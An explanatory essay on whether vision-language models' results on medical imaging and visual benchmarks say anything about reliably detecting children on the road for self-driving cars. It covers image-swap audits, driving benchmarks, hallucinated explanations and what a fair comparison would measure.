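Some recent medical models barely use the image. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked eight open-weight systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. They then repeated each question with another patient's X-ray. A system that read the X-ray properly should change its answer if the correct answer was now the opposite, and keep it otherwise. The table shows the results for six of the eight systems.

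| System | Accuracy on all questions | Correct answers changed when they should be | Correct answers changed when they should not be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B (general) | 68.8% | 53.6% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (general) | 65.0% | 48.4% | 25.7% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B (medical) | 58.2% | 53.5% | 23.9% |
| MedGemma-27B-text (medical, no images) | 55.3% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B (medical) | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
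| Mistral-Small-4-119B (general) | 46.6% | 15.0% | 13.6% |

LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question. MedGemma-27B-text, which received no images, beat two systems that did. It scored 91.8% on a subset of 452 questions where the correct answer was always "yes", which would look like expert performance to anyone who checked only the accuracy. Even the systems that used the X-rays still gave about half of their originally correct answers after the swap had made those answers wrong. They were also no more confident when a correct answer depended on the relevant part of the image than when it did not. Two radiologists scored 86% and 82% on a balanced set of 200 cases, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

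In other tests, models made more use of the image. *OpenMedReason* (2026) reports that replacing the pictures with blank ones cut accuracy by roughly 25% for each of five models and reduced the quality of their reasoning even more. *JMed48k* (2026) tested 20 models on Japanese medical licensing questions with and without the pictures. Adding the picture corrected many of the proprietary models' wrong answers and rarely made a right answer wrong. Models built for medicine seemed to guess from the text, and they scored no better than chance when the answer choices appeared only in the picture.

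The better proprietary models therefore do appear to use the medical images, so high scores should not all be dismissed as guesswork. An ordinary road detector can't guess from the wording of a question, because it doesn't receive one. For both kinds of system, though, an accuracy figure alone does not establish what the system is responding to. Engineers could test this on road images with a similar swap, replacing a child with a carton of the same size and leaving the rest of the street unchanged.

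### Do X-rays and streets share visual features?

Someone could argue that skill at diagnosis does show skill on the road, because X-rays and street scenes are both images. The early layers of a network typically respond to edges, textures and simple shapes, which appear in both. A system that has learned to find a faint fracture may therefore already have much of what it needs to find a child in shadow.

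Researchers have mostly tested transfer in the opposite direction, from everyday photographs to medicine. Raghu and colleagues reported in *Transfusion* (2019) that networks first trained on everyday photographs did little better on two large medical imaging tasks than networks trained only on the medical images. Much smaller networks did about as well. Any shared features gave little advantage when there were plenty of medical images to learn from.

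The X-ray audit by Lotfinia and colleagues supports the objection more. Two general-purpose models beat both medical models that accepted images, which suggests that broad visual training can be useful in medicine. But those two models were several times larger than the medical ones, and the largest model of all, Mistral-Small-4-119B, had the lowest accuracy of the multimodal systems. On questions about whether a finding was present, a simple classifier built on RAD-DINO, an image model specialised for X-rays, scored highest among systems that used the image. Both broad training and relevant images seem to help, but the audit was not designed to separate their effects.

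A network's skill at reading medical images does not show that it can tell a child from a box on the road. In a standard chest X-ray, the patient stands or lies in a known position close to the detector, and the image has no colour. A child at the kerb may be crouching, moving, half hidden or 60 metres away. Researchers could test directly whether the skill transfers, with fairly little computing. They could freeze the features of a medical network, train a simple classifier on them to separate children from boxes, and compare it with a classifier built on features from street images.

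### How much the medical results should count

A good medical result can still be weak evidence about the road. Its weight depends on how much likelier the result is for a system that recognises children reliably than for one that doesn't. In odds form,

odds after the result = odds before × P(result if reliable) / P(result if unreliable).

Suppose a system has a 10% chance of being reliable enough at the kerb. If 90% of reliable systems and 80% of unreliable ones would pass a medical test, passing raises that chance only to about 11%. The two percentages could well be close together for a test based on written cases, because a model with no camera input can pass it. Passing a medical test that requires the image, and checks that the system uses it, should raise the chance more.

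The medical results show that software can make expert judgements from incomplete information. This makes it more plausible that engineers could build a system that recognises children very reliably, given the right data and tests. But the results are not evidence that any existing car has such a system, and they do not measure its error rate. A few hundred images of children and cartons at the kerb would be more informative about that rate than Microsoft's 304 medical cases, though still far too few to show that it is below 1 in 100,000.

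## Whether general vision-language models narrow the gap

The best argument for transfer is that general models train on a vast range of images and text instead of one medical or driving dataset. A detector trained on street recordings may have had no examples of an armchair on a road, and it has no label for one. A vision-language model has probably been trained on thousands of pictures of armchairs, Halloween costumes and children playing in boxes. It also isn't limited to a fixed list of labels, so it can describe the object at the kerb as "a child wearing a cardboard box".

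If general vision-language models work on the road, they should help most where driving data are scarcest. Waymo reports that its vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, gives useful "hints" in situations far outside the usual training data, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand after a collision. Waymo does not report how often the hints are right.

### Four ways into the car

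A vision-language model can also drive the car itself. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes a model that uses images from two front cameras and the car's recent motion. The model writes a short explanation, for example that it must yield to a black SUV at a stop sign, and then generates a path for the next six seconds. NVIDIA trained versions with and without explanations. On challenging scenes, each version proposed six paths, and the best of the six was on average 0.87 metres from the recorded path with explanations and 0.99 metres without. Both versions started from the same base model, so the comparison measures the benefit of the explanations, not of the broad training.

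Waymo instead uses its vision-language model to give slower guidance to the component that handles quick reactions. The company considers such models too slow for real-time control and too poor at locating objects.

The third role is preparing training data, which has no two-second limit. Waymo trains large "teacher" models that are too big for a car, then trains smaller "student" models to reproduce their output. NVIDIA offers a 34-billion-parameter model, Alpamayo 2 Super, that can label recorded clips and act as a teacher. A model like this could also search a fleet's recordings for children the driving software missed. That would supply the second method a company needs to estimate its miss rate, though the search would also miss some children.

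A related kind of general model can generate rare scenes for simulation. Waymo (2026) built its simulator on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that produces interactive three-dimensional worlds. The simulator creates matching camera and lidar data for events such as a tornado or an encounter with an elephant. It can give engineers many more test scenes with crouching children, but they still have to find out how often such scenes occur on real streets.

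### Scores on rare events

The main public test of driving in rare situations is Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a set of 4,021 short recordings. They show things such as animals, furniture or a large box in the road, and pedestrians who are hard to see. In one sample of 6.4 million miles of driving, an automatic search picked out 0.1% of the distance, and human reviewers kept about a third of that.

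The system under test receives camera images and proposes a path for the next five seconds. Human raters have already scored three possible paths from 0 to 10. If the proposed path is close enough to one of them, it earns that path's score s. Otherwise it earns

s × 0.1^(d − 1),

where d is the distance between the two paths divided by the permitted distance. At 25 mph, the limit three seconds ahead is 1 metre sideways or 4 metres lengthwise. A plan 5 metres too far forward has a d of 1.25, so a score of 10 falls to 5.6. The benchmark takes the best match among the three paths, averages the results at three and five seconds, and never gives less than 4.

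The table combines results from Xu and colleagues with later ones collected or produced in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026).

| System | Language model while driving | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-Trajectory | No | 7.54 |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 7.56 |
| UniPlan | No | 7.78 |
| Poutine | Yes | 7.99 |
| NTR (two copies combined) | No | 8.05 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, with adjusted reasoning | Yes | 8.14 |

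A vision-language model has the top score, but *NTR* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is only 0.09 behind. NTR uses a small vision network pretrained on a broad collection of photographs. During training, a general image model also marked vehicles, drivable road and traffic signals to show the network which parts of each picture mattered. The researchers removed this help before testing. General training therefore seems useful, but a car may get much of the benefit without running a language model on the road.

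Seo and Joa tested the written reasoning more directly by changing how strongly it influenced Alpamayo 1.5's path. In a simulator, the standard model completed 252 of 300 scenes without having an at-fault collision or leaving the road. It completed 243 with the reasoning removed and 262 with a controller that adjusted the reasoning's influence at each step. The reasoning probably helps a little on balance, but each version drove each scene only once, and chance could account for differences this small.

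These results provide little evidence about recognition, because Waymo's benchmark measures whether a system's path resembled one that the raters scored, not whether the system detected the box or the pedestrian. The 4-metre allowance is also large enough that a car could hit a child instead of stopping short of her.

### Humanity's First Exam

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested how reliably general models answer questions that are easy for people. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They then wrote variants with different names, wording or layout, and kept those that also caused a failure. At least three of four people had to answer each original question correctly without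 tools. After further checks, 544 questions remained, in 136 families of one original and three variants.

Each of 18 models answered every question six times. If c of the six answers are right, the chance that four drawn at random are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. This is 1 for six right answers, 1/3 for five and 1/15 for four. Multiplying the results for the four questions in a family gives the chance that all 16 answers are right.

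| Model | Right on one try | All 16 right | All 16 right, vision families |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 4.1% |

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on one try but averaged 86% on the stricter measure. Visual perception errors caused 73% of wrong answers. Most often, the models misjudged a position, direction or path, or miscounted objects. About one failure in six involved something partly hidden or overlapping, as a child behind a carton would be.

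Extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. When the researchers raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its score on the stricter measure rose from 55% to 98% for mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% for vision. A model that has misread a picture can base its further reasoning on that mistake.

The exam exaggerates how often models fail at everyday tasks, because the researchers chose questions that a model had already answered wrong. The comparison with people is also incomplete, because nobody measured whether they could get 16 in a row. People got 91% of the original questions right on one try, less than the best models, and typically took about a minute per question, far longer than a driver has. In the larger set of candidate questions, however, people were most accurate on pictures, where the models did worst.

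Another new test suggests that models are still far from solving easy questions about pictures. *HumanSightBench* (2026) contains 2,876 visual questions that people had shown they could answer. The best of eight models answered 65.6% of them correctly at least once in three tries.

### Small models on road scenes

Neither exam tests driving. In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) asked six open models yes-or-no questions about street images, such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights. The highest accuracy was 78% on a set of bad-weather and clear scenes and 80% on junction scenes. On questions about hazards at junctions, accuracy ranged from 34% to 81%.

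The researchers also edited clear scenes to add fog, rain or snow. The models' answers changed in only 13% to 39% of cases. Some answers should have stayed the same, so these aren't error rates, but a model at the bottom of that range was probably making little use of the weather. The models' explanations sometimes mentioned wet roads or blocked views that were not in the picture. Some models gave confident driving advice when the picture was blank, much as some medical models answered questions without using the X-ray.

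These models have only 2 to 8 billion parameters, and none had extra training for the test, so the results are a poor guide to Waymo's system or to the largest models of late 2026. The results are more relevant to general models that a company has shrunk to fit in a car. Training for driving doesn't remove every weakness. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, 2026) tested five models, including Alpamayo 1.5, on degraded images. The changes in accuracy and in the reliability of the models' confidence varied by model and dataset, and a method meant to correct this helped only in some cases.

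### Which limits are likely to last

Delay seems to be a temporary problem. A language model produces its explanation one piece at a time, so longer explanations take longer. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) identifies producing the explanation as the main source of delay in NVIDIA's earlier model, followed by generating the path. *Alpamayo-R1* reports a total delay of 99 milliseconds in road tests, which is fast enough for the brown object at the kerb. However, speed usually requires a smaller model, and the small, fast models did far worse on Humanity's First Exam. Better chips should ease that trade-off. Recognising a child may also not require a long explanation, since extra reasoning helped little with pictures.

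Run-to-run variation is also shrinking. Answers vary because a model normally picks each word partly at random. Engineers can switch this randomness off, as Gangisetty and colleagues did, but the model may still give the same wrong answer every time. For GPT-6.2 Astra, at least one of its four answers was right on 97.9% of the exam's questions, and all four were right on 97.5%. Almost all its errors were therefore on questions it got wrong every time. Its lower score for whole families came from about a dozen such questions, nearly all in different families.

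A car could query the same model several times and take a vote, which would remove random errors but not these persistent ones. Adding a second company's model might not help much either. In one family of questions about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, though most passed the other three. Some of this overlap comes from how the researchers selected the questions. If the overlap also occurs on the road, two general models would share blind spots, as a camera and a lidar do in smoke.

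It is less clear whether errors persist across small changes. When one of the best 12 models failed on any of the four versions in a family, it usually failed on only one. This is encouraging for a moving car, because its view of a child keeps changing. But the versions differ from one another more than successive camera frames do, and the car may have only two seconds of frames.

Invented objects, often called hallucinations, are harder to eliminate. *Alpamayo-R1* explains that training a model to predict the next word does not force its explanation to match the image, so the explanation may cite causes that aren't in the scene. NVIDIA added a training stage in which another model graded the explanations, and this raised their quality score by 45%. The later Alpamayo 1.5 still makes errors. In an example from Seo and Joa, its explanation called for a lane change that the road did not allow,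 and its planned path made the same change. A model can also give a sound explanation and then drive differently, the problem named in the title of *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026).

Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that even the best models still hallucinate and that a car has no "refresh" button. Other sensors can catch some of these errors. If the model detects a child where the lidar measures empty road, the software can discount the detection. The opposite error, where the model classifies a child as a box, is harder to catch because the lidar only shows that something is there. Better training should keep making both errors rarer, but it will still be difficult to show how rare they have become, which is the same statistical problem as for any other perception system.

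### What a fair comparison would measure

General models and dedicated driving systems are currently evaluated on different tests. NVIDIA comes closest to comparing them. On a set of reasoning questions about driving, OpenAI's general model GPT-5.5 scored 0.50 and NVIDIA's driving model, Alpamayo 2 Super, scored 0.43. A second test required models to draw boxes around the objects they mentioned. The score was the area shared by the drawn box and the correct one, divided by the total area the two covered. Alpamayo 2 Super scored 0.71 and the general model Qwen3-VL scored 0.17. A car needs both abilities, because it must locate a child as well as recognize her to steer around her. The second test used NVIDIA's own data, which probably favoured its model, but the gap also suggests that training for driving can correct much of general models' weakness at locating objects.

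A fair test would run both systems on the same recorded encounters, using hardware that fits in a car. It would count a child as found only if the system located and recognised her in time for the car to brake. Neither system would get a question that mentioned the child. The encounters would include children crouching, in costume and half hidden, and the same streets with a cardboard box in the child's place. Engineers would repeat each encounter with small changes in light and position, and record false alarms as well as misses.

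Since Waymo's cars already use both kinds of component, the most useful figure would be the share of the dedicated system's misses that the vision-language model catches. If the dedicated system misses 1 child in 1,000 and the vision-language model catches 60% of those, the combined miss rate falls to 1 in 2,500. Engineers could measure that 60% to within about six percentage points using 300 known misses, but they would have to find those misses without the vision-language model.

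They would also need to compare the result with simply lowering the dedicated detector's threshold until it causes as many needless slowdowns as adding the general model does. If the lower threshold finds just as many of the children the detector originally missed, the general model has added nothing. A few hundred misses would be enough to settle this. No company appears to have published such a comparison.
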